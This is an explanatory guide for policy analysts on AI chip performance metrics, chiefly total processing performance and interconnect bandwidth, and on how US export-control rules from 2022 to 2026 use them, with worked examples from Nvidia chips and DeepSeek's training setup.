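# Chip and computing metrics for analysts of AI export controls and compute governance

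## The hardware and the rules that measure it

Export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain processors abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has identified those processors mostly by whether figures such as peak speed cross thresholds set in regulation. Compute governance, the broader idea that governments can monitor or limit AI development through the hardware it needs, relies on the same figures. They include operations per second, bandwidth, memory capacity, silicon area and transistor counts, each of which describes only one part of a large machine.

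### From transistor to cluster

A transistor is a microscopic switch whose on and off states stand for 1 and 0. Chipmakers build billions of them on a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cut it into small rectangles called dies. More transistors on a die generally mean more processing power, but a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect, so a smaller share of the dies on each wafer works. *Technology trends in computing hardware and their impacts on high-performance scientific computing* (Hanindhito, Fathi and colleagues, 2025) explains this trade-off for scientists who are not hardware engineers. The trade-off has pushed manufacturers towards joining several dies in one package, the finished component that a customer would call a chip. In an AI processor, the package usually holds one or more logic dies, which do the calculating, and beside them stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM),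 which hold the data.

Most of these processors are graphics processing units (GPUs) or close relatives. A general-purpose processor uses much of its silicon to determine the next operation and fetch the data for it. Machine learning mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so it needs less of that circuitry, and a GPU can use the space for arithmetic units. Hanindhito and colleagues compare this to well-behaved work that needs fewer managers, which leaves room for more workers.

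Several packages, often eight, go into a server alongside ordinary processors, and a network joins anywhere from a handful to many thousands of servers into a cluster. Communication tends to get slower at each step outward from package to server to cluster. Part of the reason is that the number of transistors on a chip has grown much faster than the number of pins that carry data on and off the chip. A processor with plenty of arithmetic capacity can therefore sit idle while it waits for data.

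A performance figure for "the chip" could describe a bare die, a packaged chip or a circuit board, and the rules specify which to use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its guide to the October 2023 rule that companies must calculate performance at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape control by mounting several weaker chips on one board. Makers often disable part of a die during testing and packaging, so a bare die may have a higher rating than the product it ends up in.

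No single figure ranks chips for every job. Clock frequency, the rate at which a chip's transistors switch in step, long served as a rough measure of performance. Hanindhito and colleagues use two imaginary chips to show how it fails. Chip A's clock runs twice as fast as chip B's, but A needs eight clock cycles for a floating-point operation (arithmetic on numbers that may have a fractional part), while B needs two. B therefore finishes in about half the time on work that is almost all floating-point arithmetic, while A finishes in about half the time on work with hardly any.

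### Training, running and number formats

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights. The chips run examples through the model, measure the error in the output, work backwards to find how each weight contributed to it, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. They repeat this many times. The processor does the multiplying and adding, and memory holds the weights, the intermediate results and the running records needed for the adjustments. A large training run divides the work among thousands of processors that must keep exchanging partial results, so slow links between chips leave expensive processors idle.

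Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, leaves the weights fixed. A language model usually writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the weights it needs from memory again. With few users, the chip finishes its arithmetic before the next weights arrive, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. With many users at once, the chip can apply each weight it reads to several requests, so raw processing speed matters more. The links between chips also matter when the model is too big for one chip's memory. Training can also involve a lot of inference, because developers now train models partly by having them produce answers and rewarding the good ones.

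Chips do this arithmetic in number formats of different lengths, measured in bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Floating-point formats use some bits for a scale, as scientific notation does, and the rest for a sign and digits, while integer formats space their values evenly. Shorter numbers are less precise but take up less memory. A model with 100 billion weights fills 200 gigabytes at 16 bits, 100 at 8 and 50 at 4, and a chip moves the smaller versions in proportionately less time. Many chips also complete more operations per second on shorter numbers. Developers use 8-bit and 4-bit formats where the lost precision does little harm, more readily for running models than for training them. An advertised speed therefore means little without its bit length, and the main US measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies speed by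 bit length.

### How a US chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes and administers the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations include the Commerce Control List, which has a coded entry for each kind of controlled item. In its first rule on AI chips, BIS (2022) created entry 3A090 for high-performance chips and entry 4A090 for computers and electronic assemblies that contain them. Some products that contain such chips belong to other entries, so BIS (2023) added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine entries to cover them. Entry 3A090 now has paragraphs .a and .b for processors and .c for high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

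Many of these chips are made outside the United States. The regulations apply to them through foreign direct product rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that these rules place certain foreign-made items under US jurisdiction because their makers used US technology, software or tools.

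A headline about Washington banning or freeing a chip may refer to any of four legal provisions, and it matters a good deal which.

A control parameter is a technical threshold that decides whether an item belongs in an entry. For the processors in 3A090, the parameters are TPP and performance density (TPP divided by silicon area). Whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres also matters. The parameters do not refer to any country.

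The licence requirement determines which countries a listed item cannot be sent to without permission. In 2022 it covered China. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to groups of countries that raise national security or missile concerns or are under a US arms embargo, 44 countries and Macau by CSET's count. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for buyers whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States. A chip can thus come under a new requirement without any change in how BIS measures it. Entry 3A090 also sets out the licence requirements separately from the technical thresholds. Within a month of issuing *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS corrected one row of the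 entry's licence table so that the requirement applied to paragraph .a, instead of to everything except paragraph .a. The correction did not change the technical thresholds.

Under the licence exceptions in the 2023 rule, a company could ship Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip to a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam without a licence, but had to file an expedited application to send the same chip to China, according to CSET's examples.

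Exports that need a licence can still go ahead if officials approve them, and the chance of approval depends on the licence review policy, the standard by which officials decide applications. They refuse almost everything under a presumption of denial, grant almost everything under a presumption of approval, and weigh each application under case-by-case review. In a 2023 example from CSET, Nvidia's H100, a leading data-centre chip of the time, needed a licence for Saudi Arabia whoever the buyer was. An application to supply a subsidiary of the French firm OVHcloud there would probably succeed, while one to supply a subsidiary of China's Alibaba would probably fail.

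The January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 changed only this third provision. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of H200-class chips from the United States to China or Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It amended parts 742, 744 and 748 of the regulations but not part 774, the control list, so the H200 remained a 3A090 chip and exporters still needed a licence. To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter also had to certify, among other things, that the sales would not delay American orders, and to send samples to an independent US laboratory for testing. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply without a presumption of denial. The rule's limits on TPP and memory bandwidth determine which of the two review standards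 applies to an application and do not change the control parameters.

An end-use control depends on what someone will do with the item. The 2022 rule included one for supercomputers in China. The November 2026 rule added another, in section 744.24, for data centres anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. It applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of that use, in the legal sense, and it can apply to a data centre that takes on such customers long after the chips arrived. Commercial recommender systems, such as those behind online shops and social media, are exempt. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) describes a threshold that adds up TPP across a whole facility, or across several linked ones,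 whereas 3A090 applies TPP to individual chips. An end-use control also has its own licence requirement and review policy, which is case by case for this one.

### The rules since 2022

BIS often releases a rule days before officially publishing it, and parts of the rule may take effect later. It released the 2023 rule on 17 October, published it on 25 October and put it into effect on 17 November. Writers use all three dates, but the table below uses publication dates.

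| Published | Main change | Provisions chiefly affected |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2022 | Creates 3A090 and 4A090 and restricts exports to China | All four |
| 25 October 2023 | Replaces the chip tests and adds many countries | All four |
| 5 December 2024 | Adds HBM to 3A090, with new rules on chipmaking equipment | Control parameter, licence requirement |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule (15th) extends licensing worldwide; foundry rule (16th) makes chip factories presume control | Licence requirement |
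| 15 January 2026 | Moves H200-class chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review | Licence review policy |
| 19 November 2026 | Covers remote access through data centres and adds five countries | End-use control, licence requirement |

The AI Diffusion Rule can mislead anyone who consults old copies of the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* combined the worldwide licence requirement for top chips with a new control on the weights of certain advanced AI models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but removed the text only in November 2026. Between those dates, entry 3A090 still showed the worldwide requirement, and Morrison Foerster point to uncertainty over which parts of the rule still applied. The newest rule is also harder to search because, under an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence"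 or "SI" wherever earlier rules have "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

### Who can follow the rules

Complaints about complexity began with the 2022 rule. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that only a small group of experts in both export regulations and semiconductors could fully understand it. The commenter predicted that smaller firms, and even big multinationals without that expertise, would either not know whether they were complying or stop legal trade out of caution. BIS printed the comment in its 2023 rule and disagreed with it, but still rewrote 3A090 to simplify the calculations. In its December 2024 rule, BIS conceded that narrowly aimed controls tend to be more complex than broad ones.

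The rewriting made the arithmetic easier, but the inputs can be hard to find. When CSET applied the 2023 tests to more than 100 chips, it could not find the die area of some of them, so it could not calculate their performance density.

Foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs, have had trouble too. They have the design file, but according to CSET they lack the technology to work out TPP or performance density from it and mostly take the customer's word. In its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) similarly found that contracts could forbid a foundry to analyse the file, that performance is hard to judge from a design in any case, and that a dishonest customer could misstate it. An earlier warning sign, more than 50 billion transistors in a product with HBM, had missed chips that met the 3A090 thresholds with fewer. BIS therefore made foundries and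 packaging companies presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise, based partly on the manufacturing process and the transistor count. Neither measures how fast a chip runs, but a foundry knows its own process and can check the count with the company that packages the chip.

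## Processing speed and total processing performance

Anyone classifying an AI chip starts by comparing its total processing performance (TPP) with a threshold of 4,800, except foundries, which may have to estimate from a transistor count. Since the October 2023 revision, a processor with a TPP of 4,800 or more has fallen under paragraph .a of entry 3A090, whatever its silicon area or intended market. The 2022 rule used the same threshold but applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at a certain minimum speed.

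### The formula

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines TPP in its technical notes to 3A090:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can complete per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation calculates A × B + C. These operations make up most of the computation in machine learning.

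The factor of 2 follows chipmakers' convention of counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The rate on a datasheet (the maker's summary of a chip's specifications), given in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second), therefore normally equals 2 × MacTOPS already. For most purposes, TPP is the datasheet rate times the bit length, and doubling the datasheet rate again gives twice the true TPP.

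Nvidia's early Tensor Cores, matrix-arithmetic units introduced in 2017, illustrate how such a rate is calculated. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming et al., 2026) reports that each one multiplied two four-by-four grids of 16-bit numbers and added a third grid in every clock cycle. Each of the 16 entries in the result needs four multiply-accumulates, for a total of 64 per cycle. A hypothetical chip with 1,000 of these units, running at 1.5 billion cycles per second, would complete 96 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so the chip's datasheet would list 192 TFLOPS. Multiplying by the bit length of 16 gives a TPP of 3,072.

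Bit length here means the number of bits in the longest input to the multiplication. Those Tensor Cores could add their products into a 32-bit running total, but the inputs had 16 bits, so processing speed is multiplied by 16.

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies speed by bit length because most AI chips roughly double their speed each time the bit length halves. A limit on speed alone would give the same chip a different score for each number format. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Entry 3A991.p, a much lighter control on less powerful chips, doesn't multiply by bit length. Its threshold is 8 TOPS, so 8 trillion operations per second count the same on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers.

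If a chip departs from the doubling pattern, its number formats give different TPPs, and the highest one counts. Otherwise a maker could report the format with the lowest score. The notes also call for dense rates (speeds on ordinary matrices) and for the highest rate the manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure". "Annual" looks like a misprint for "a manual", and the Bureau of Industry and Security left it in when it reprinted the entry in February 2025.

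Summing over processing units matters for chips with several dies or several kinds of calculating engine, but it can overstate a chip's speed. Nvidia's data-centre chips, for example, contain both Tensor Cores and ordinary cores but cannot deliver both peak rates at once, so Del Sozzo and colleagues count only the Tensor Core rate.

### Four Nvidia chips

The table applies the formula to four data-centre chips. The A100 dates from 2020, the H100 from 2022 and the B300 from 2025. Nvidia designed the H20 mainly for export under the US controls. The rates for the A100, H100 and H20 come from Nvidia's specifications, and the rate for the B300 comes from Del Sozzo and colleagues.

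| Chip | Dense peak rate (trillions of operations per second) | Bit length | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| H100 | 989.4 | 16 | 15,830 | 3.3 |
| H20 | 148 | 16 | 2,368 | 0.49 |
| B300 | 14,000 | 4 | 56,000 | 11.7 |

The A100 exceeds the threshold by only 4 per cent. The H100 figure is for the fastest version. The full H100 die has 18,432 ordinary cores, but Nvidia sells boards with 16,896 or 14,592 of them switched on, partly so that it can use dies with a few defects. TPP therefore differs between H100 boards, and an analyst needs to know which board a figure is for.

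Del Sozzo and colleagues put the gap between the B300 and the H20, the best chip Nvidia could export under the 2025 rules, at 23.6 times. The gap fell to 3.54 times once Washington agreed to sales of the H200, which has the H100's processing speed and more memory. Dividing the table's 56,000 by 2,368 and by 15,830 gives the same ratios.

The B300's TPP comes from its 4-bit rate. At 8 bits, the chip performs 4,500 trillion operations per second, which gives a score of 36,000. The 16-bit score is the same if the 16-bit rate is half the 8-bit rate, as is usual. But the 4-bit rate is 3.1 times the 8-bit rate, instead of the usual two, which raises the TPP to 56,000. Nvidia made room for the faster 4-bit arithmetic partly by leaving out most of the circuitry for 64-bit arithmetic.

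Because 4-bit numbers are less suited to training, the B300's lead in training is smaller than its TPP suggests. Its peak speed in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic is about 2.3 times the H100's and 15 times the H20's, while its TPP is 3.54 and 23.6 times theirs. An exporter still has to use the TPP of 56,000, since the highest value decides the classification. The lower ratios are better for estimating how far a control sets back someone's training.

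### Why BIS rewrote the 2022 measure

The 4,800 threshold first appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), where it applied to bit length multiplied by TOPS. That formula is nearly the same as the one for total processing performance. One commenter pointed out that TOPS depends on the meaning of "operations", a term that BIS had not defined and the industry used inconsistently.

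The A100's score depended on what counted as an operation. The chip completes 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second at 16 bits. Counting each as two operations gives a score of 4,992, but counting each as one gives 2,496, about half the threshold. Bit length was also ambiguous. Using the 32-bit running total instead of the 16-bit inputs, and still counting two operations, gives 9,984. Probably nobody doubted that BIS meant to control the A100, but the maker of a less famous chip had no such knowledge of BIS's intent to guide its calculation.

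One commenter thought that a phrase about "bit-manipulation operations" could cover any data processing, and asked what it meant for parts of network routers and switches. BIS replied that it had not intended to cover telecommunications equipment. Another commenter wanted a practical manual and raised the case of programmable chips, which have no processing speed of their own until the buyer configures their circuits.

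In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conceded that the notes on "bits × TOPS" allowed several ways of calculating it, and replaced the metric with total processing performance (TPP). BIS had considered working on the problem with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, through which it consults industry, but decided that simplifying the text would work better. The new notes specify how to count operations and which bit length to use. They help less with programmable chips, whose theoretical maximum still depends on what a buyer could build from the circuits.

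The Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted the definition without changes in 2025 and relied on it again in January 2026, when it offered case-by-case review to some chips with a TPP below 21,000.

### MTOPS and Adjusted Peak Performance

Short number formats caused problems for computer export controls long before AI chips. For more than a decade, US rules ranked computers by Composite Theoretical Performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The threshold for the main national security control was 260 MTOPS until 1998, when the government raised it to 2,000, and later raised it several more times. A much lower threshold elsewhere in the regulations, 6 MTOPS, was roughly the performance of an Intel 386, a 1980s desktop processor.

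The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) paper *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes two developments that undermined the measure. One was clustering, which let buyers link large numbers of cheap, widely available processors into a fast machine. Chinese clusters of this kind had reached the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. Controls on finished computers are much less effective when customers can assemble their own. MTOPS made this harder to handle because it rated off-the-shelf systems about as highly as vector supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers. BIS considered vector supercomputers more significant for national security.

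Ordinary desktop processors had also acquired fast arithmetic on short number formats to handle sound and video. MTOPS counted this arithmetic, and so overstated the processors' ability to do scientific calculations by up to a factor of two.

BIS replaced the measure with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), following an agreement among the 40 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. APP counts only 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. To calculate it, each processor's peak rate is multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for others, and the results are added up across the computer. The first control level was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and a machine built from non-vector processors reached at 2.5 trillion. By late 2023 the level was 70 weighted teraflops.

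APP is still in force, and a computer can exceed both the APP limit and the limit for AI chips. BIS told a commenter in 2023 that APP applies to the combined performance of many chips, while the 3A090 figure applies to a single chip. Controlling individual chips partly addresses the clustering problem, since each controlled chip used to build a cluster needs a licence. It doesn't address clusters built from chips just below the limit.

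The two measures can also rank chips differently. In 2006, BIS treated short-format arithmetic as inflating a computer's score, whereas short-format arithmetic usually determines a chip's TPP. Among Nvidia's fastest chips, 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has since fallen, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. The B300 has the highest TPP of any chip they examined, but AMD's MI355X, released in the same year, is about 63 times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic. Weapons simulations have traditionally used 64-bit numbers, so TPP would do little to help a government worried about them decide which of the two chips to restrict.

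### Misread datasheets

Advertised speeds often assume sparse matrices, in which many entries are zero. Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2020 can double their peak rate by skipping some of the zeros when at least two of every four consecutive values are zero. The most prominent 8-bit figure for Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip, about 1,321 trillion operations per second, is a sparse rate, and multiplying it by 8 gives 10,570. The correct TPP is 5,285, based on the dense rate of about 661 trillion. The RTX 4090 exceeds the 4,800 threshold either way, but the same mistake would make any chip with a true TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 appear to exceed it.

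Comparisons across bit lengths go wrong in a similar way. The best-known example is "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which is the claim that the company's chips became 1,000 times faster at AI between 2016 and 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues trace the claim to two figures: 19 trillion operations per second for the P100, at 16 bits, and 20,000 trillion for the B200, at 4 bits and with sparse matrices. Removing sparsity halves the second figure to 10,000. Multiplying each rate by its bit length then gives 304 for the P100 and 40,000 for the B200. That is a gain of about 130 times, or roughly 84 per cent a year, compared with the 138 per cent a year implied by the headline figure. They also object to projecting the headline trend forward, since number formats cannot keep getting shorter.

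FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse because datasheets use "TFLOPS" for a rate, and the final S looks like a plural. A FLOP is one operation, so a number of FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s measures how fast a machine does it. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak for a whole day would complete about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that rate, a job of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1,000 H100s 117 days, or 10,000 H100s about 12 days. It would take considerably longer in practice because real work does not run at peak speed. Someone who writes "the model needed 10²⁵ FLOP/s" when they mean 10²⁵ FLOP has described a machine as fast as about ten billion H100s, instead of an amount of work that a much smaller cluster can finish in a few months.

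### How fast peak speed has grown

As chips improve, more of them exceed any fixed TPP threshold. To measure the pace of improvement, Del Sozzo and colleagues collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre processors released from the mid-2000s to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each characteristic. They used dense rates for the main results and treated each bit length separately.

| Characteristic | Annual growth | Doubling time |
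|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62.3% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit speed | 51.4% | 1.67 years |
| 64-bit speed, depending on how much hardware the chip gives it | 20.1–40.1% | 2.05–3.79 years |
| Memory capacity | 23.4% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 years |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.03 years |
| Power rating | 4.6% | about 15 years |

At the rate 16-bit performance has grown, a threshold left unchanged for three years falls behind by a factor of about four. The total processing performance threshold of 4,800 has not changed since 2022. It is just below the score of Nvidia's best chip of 2020, and the B300's score is almost twelve times as high as the threshold. A fixed threshold may suit a government that wants to hold a rival at a fixed level of capability, but a government that wants to keep a constant lead has to raise it.

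Estimates of the growth rate depend on the sample. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found growth of only 36 per cent a year at 16 bits. It covered 170 devices of many kinds and analysed Tensor Core speeds separately from ordinary ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for pooling the two, because both types of core share limited space on the same die and a buyer uses whichever is faster. Their estimate is probably the better guide for export controls, since the rules mainly cover data-centre chips and TPP uses the highest rate available.

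Their 16-bit trend is less suitable for forecasting. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the earlier part of the series uses 32-bit speeds. Adding 16-bit circuits and then Tensor Cores produced a one-time performance gain of about a factor of ten within a few years.

### What peak speed leaves out

A chip's peak speed is partly theoretical. Nvidia calculates its advertised rates at the boost clock, a speed that a chip can hold only for a limited time before it exceeds its power rating and heat forces it to slow down. Chips also run below their peak when they have to wait for data. This shortfall has probably grown, because 16-bit speed has doubled more than twice as often as memory bandwidth. TPP counts a chip's arithmetic units at full speed even while they are idle.

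TPP also doesn't measure the speed of the links between chips. After the 2022 rule, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market from essentially the same silicon as the A100 and H100, but with slower connections to other chips. The H800 was also slower at 64-bit arithmetic. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of the H800, the best chip allowed under the 2022 rule, and also 3.54 times the TPP of the H200. The H800's slower links and weaker 64-bit arithmetic therefore don't lower its TPP.

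Total processing performance also doesn't account for software. At 16 bits, Nvidia's best chip was five times as fast as AMD's in 2017, but by 2025 AMD's best was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's. Nvidia has still kept its hold on the market, and Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute a good part of that to its programming tools, which they consider more efficient and better supported than AMD's.

Officials have long known that peak speed is an incomplete measure. Before the 2006 change, the government considered formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth, but rejected them because they were hard to define or would have required even more confidential data from manufacturers. APP's weights of 0.9 for vector machines and 0.3 for others were a rough substitute, based on how each type performed across a range of real applications. TPP has no such adjustment. For chips that might qualify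 for case-by-case review, the Bureau of Industry and Security now requires exporters to report TPP along with memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and the power the chip draws at its maximum TPP.

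## Interconnect bandwidth and the 2022 test

Total processing performance (TPP) measures the performance of a single chip, but training a large model takes many chips that keep exchanging partial results. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, excluding its memory. For about a year after October 2022, the US test for an AI chip included a condition on interconnect bandwidth, and a processor fell under entry 3A090 only if it met both that condition and one other. Nvidia slowed the interconnects on two of its best chips and kept selling them in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the interconnect condition in 2023.

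### Four ways to divide a training run

Engineers have four main ways to divide a training run among chips, and large runs combine several of them.

In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a copy of the whole model and processes different examples. At the end of every step, the chips combine their calculated adjustments so every copy starts the next step with the same weights. This exchange is large, at roughly one number per weight, but it happens only once per step.

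Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across chips. Each chip calculates part of the result, and the chips must combine their parts in every layer of the model before any can continue. Because this happens so often, engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within a server, where the links are fastest.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few consecutive layers, as on an assembly line. Each chip passes on only the output of its last layer, which greatly reduces traffic. But the last chips sit idle until the first results reach them, and the first chips run out of work before the last ones finish. Engineers call this idle time a bubble.

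Expert parallelism is for "mixture-of-experts" models, whose layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. Each token passes through only a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, so each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to be sent back. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 256 experts in most of its layers. It sends each token to eight of them, plus a further expert that every token uses.

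### Reading a bandwidth figure

Inside a server, Nvidia's chips exchange data over NVLink, the company's own connection, which in some newer systems joins all the chips in a rack. Traffic between servers goes through network cards and switches, often using the InfiniBand networking standard, and is much slower. A chip usually reaches its network card over PCIe, the general-purpose connection found in most computers.

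Manufacturers quote interconnect speeds in different ways. For a network card, they normally give gigabits per second in one direction. For NVLink, they give gigabytes per second (GB/s) and add the two directions together. A byte is eight bits, so a "400-gigabit" network card carries 50 GB/s each way, while a "400 GB/s" NVLink connection carries 200 GB/s each way, four times as much.

The difference shows up in transfer times. Suppose a model has 10 billion weights and the chips have to share one 16-bit adjustment for each. The full set of adjustments takes up 20 gigabytes, so the time in seconds to send it once is 20 divided by the link's one-way speed in gigabytes per second.

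| Link | Advertised speed | Speed in one direction | Time to send 20 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network card | 400 gigabits per second, each way | 50 GB/s | 0.40 seconds |
| A800 or H800 NVLink | 400 GB/s, both ways combined | 200 GB/s | 0.10 seconds |
| A100 NVLink | 600 GB/s, both ways combined | 300 GB/s | 0.067 seconds |
| H100 NVLink | 900 GB/s, both ways combined | 450 GB/s | 0.044 seconds |

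A data transfer that takes a tenth of a second matters more the more often the chips have to stop for it. If it happens once per step, it may not matter at all, because the chips can often send data while they calculate, but if they have to stop for it in every layer, the delays soon add up.

Technical papers often give one-way bandwidth figures without clearly saying so. DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) lists 900 GB/s for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips. That figure covers one direction, while the H100's usual 900 GB/s figure covers both, so the GB200's links are twice as fast.

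Real transfers are also slower than the rated speed. DeepSeek got about 160 of the H800's 200 GB/s over NVLink and planned on 40 of the 50 GB/s from its network cards. Bandwidth hardly matters for very small messages, because starting and finishing the transfer takes nearly all the time. DeepSeek's 64-byte transfers took 3.33 microseconds over NVLink but only 2.8 over InfiniBand between nearby servers.

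### The two conditions

Under the 2022 text of 3A090, the Bureau of Industry and Security controlled a chip if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting both directions and all its inputs and outputs but leaving out volatile memory (working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off).
- It scored at least 4,800 on bit length multiplied by trillions of operations per second, the forerunner of TPP.

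The first condition applied to the chip's total transfer rate, including both NVLink and PCIe. The A800 has 400 GB/s of NVLink and 64 GB/s of PCIe, for a total of 464 GB/s, which is well below the threshold. The total excluded traffic between the chip and its own memory, which is about 2,000 GB/s for the A800 and would have put it over the threshold. As with processing speed, BIS used the highest transfer rate that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

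The condition also covered any chip that could be programmed to reach 600 GB/s, so a maker could not sell a fast chip with a software limit that the buyer could remove. When the A800 appeared, an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, according to Clarke's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*.

Because a chip had to meet both conditions, its maker could free it by lowering either figure.

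| Chip | NVLink speed, both ways combined | Processing score | Under 3A090 in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | 4,992 | Yes |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | 4,992 | No |
| H100 | 900 GB/s | 15,830 | Yes |
| H800 | 400 GB/s | 15,830 | No |

Slowing the H100's links was an easy choice because it didn't reduce the chip's processing speed. Getting its processing score below 4,800 would have meant cutting that speed by about 70 per cent.

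### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, before BIS published the rule in October. The A800 differs from the A100 only in NVLink speed, according to Lenovo Press' product guide *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*. Lenovo had withdrawn its A800 products by 26 October 2023, a day after BIS published the revised rule.

The H800 followed in early 2023, and its link speed caused more confusion. Reuters, citing a source in the Chinese chip industry, reported that Nvidia had cut the H100's transfer rate by about half. Tom's Hardware and Data Center Dynamics both gave the new rate as 300 GB/s, which is half the A100's 600 GB/s, not half the 900 GB/s of the main version of the H100. Nvidia declined to give the exact differences, so reporters had no official figure to check against.

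The correct figure is 400 GB/s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, written by DeepSeek engineers who ran about 2,000 of these chips, reports that Nvidia reduced NVLink from 900 to 400 GB/s, or by 56 per cent. "About half" was therefore a fair description, and the error came from halving 600 instead of 900. The 600 might also have come from the plug-in card version of the H100, which has 600 GB/s of NVLink. But 300 would still be wrong, because a specification sheet from the supplier Integral System lists 400 GB/s for the card version of the H800 too.

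Analysts sometimes see the same chip's interconnect bandwidth given as 200 or 160 GB/s. The first figure is the bandwidth in one direction, and the second is what DeepSeek achieved in practice.

The cut to the H800's 64-bit arithmetic was much deeper, from 24 trillion operations per second to 0.8 trillion on the card version.

### What slower links cost DeepSeek

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight. Its most direct response to the slower NVLink was to avoid tensor parallelism during training, which *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* attributes to the limited bandwidth. To fit the model into memory without it, the engineers had to save memory in other ways, for example by recalculating some intermediate results when needed instead of storing them. They still used tensor parallelism to run the finished model, across groups of four chips.

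DeepSeek relied instead on pipeline parallelism with 16 stages and expert parallelism across 64 chips in eight servers. This meant that tokens constantly had to cross between servers, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that communication took about as long as calculation. Doing one after the other would have left the arithmetic units idle about half the time.

DeepSeek's main solution was a schedule called DualPipe. It pairs a piece of the forward pass, which produces an output, with a piece of the backward pass, which works out the adjustments, so that a chip can calculate for one piece while it sends data for the other. DualPipe also feeds examples in from both ends of the pipeline at once, which shortens the bubble but requires a second copy of the model's weights in memory. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that other researchers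 later found how to remove the two-directional part, so some of the extra memory use was avoidable.

DeepSeek also reduced the amount of data its chips had to exchange. A token's eight experts could be in eight different servers, which would mean sending the token over the slow network eight times. DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The token crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips inside. The engineers also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved the traffic in that direction, but kept 16 bits for the results sent back to preserve accuracy. They tried a more compact number format but dropped it because packing and unpacking the numbers could add 50 to 100 per cent to the communication time.

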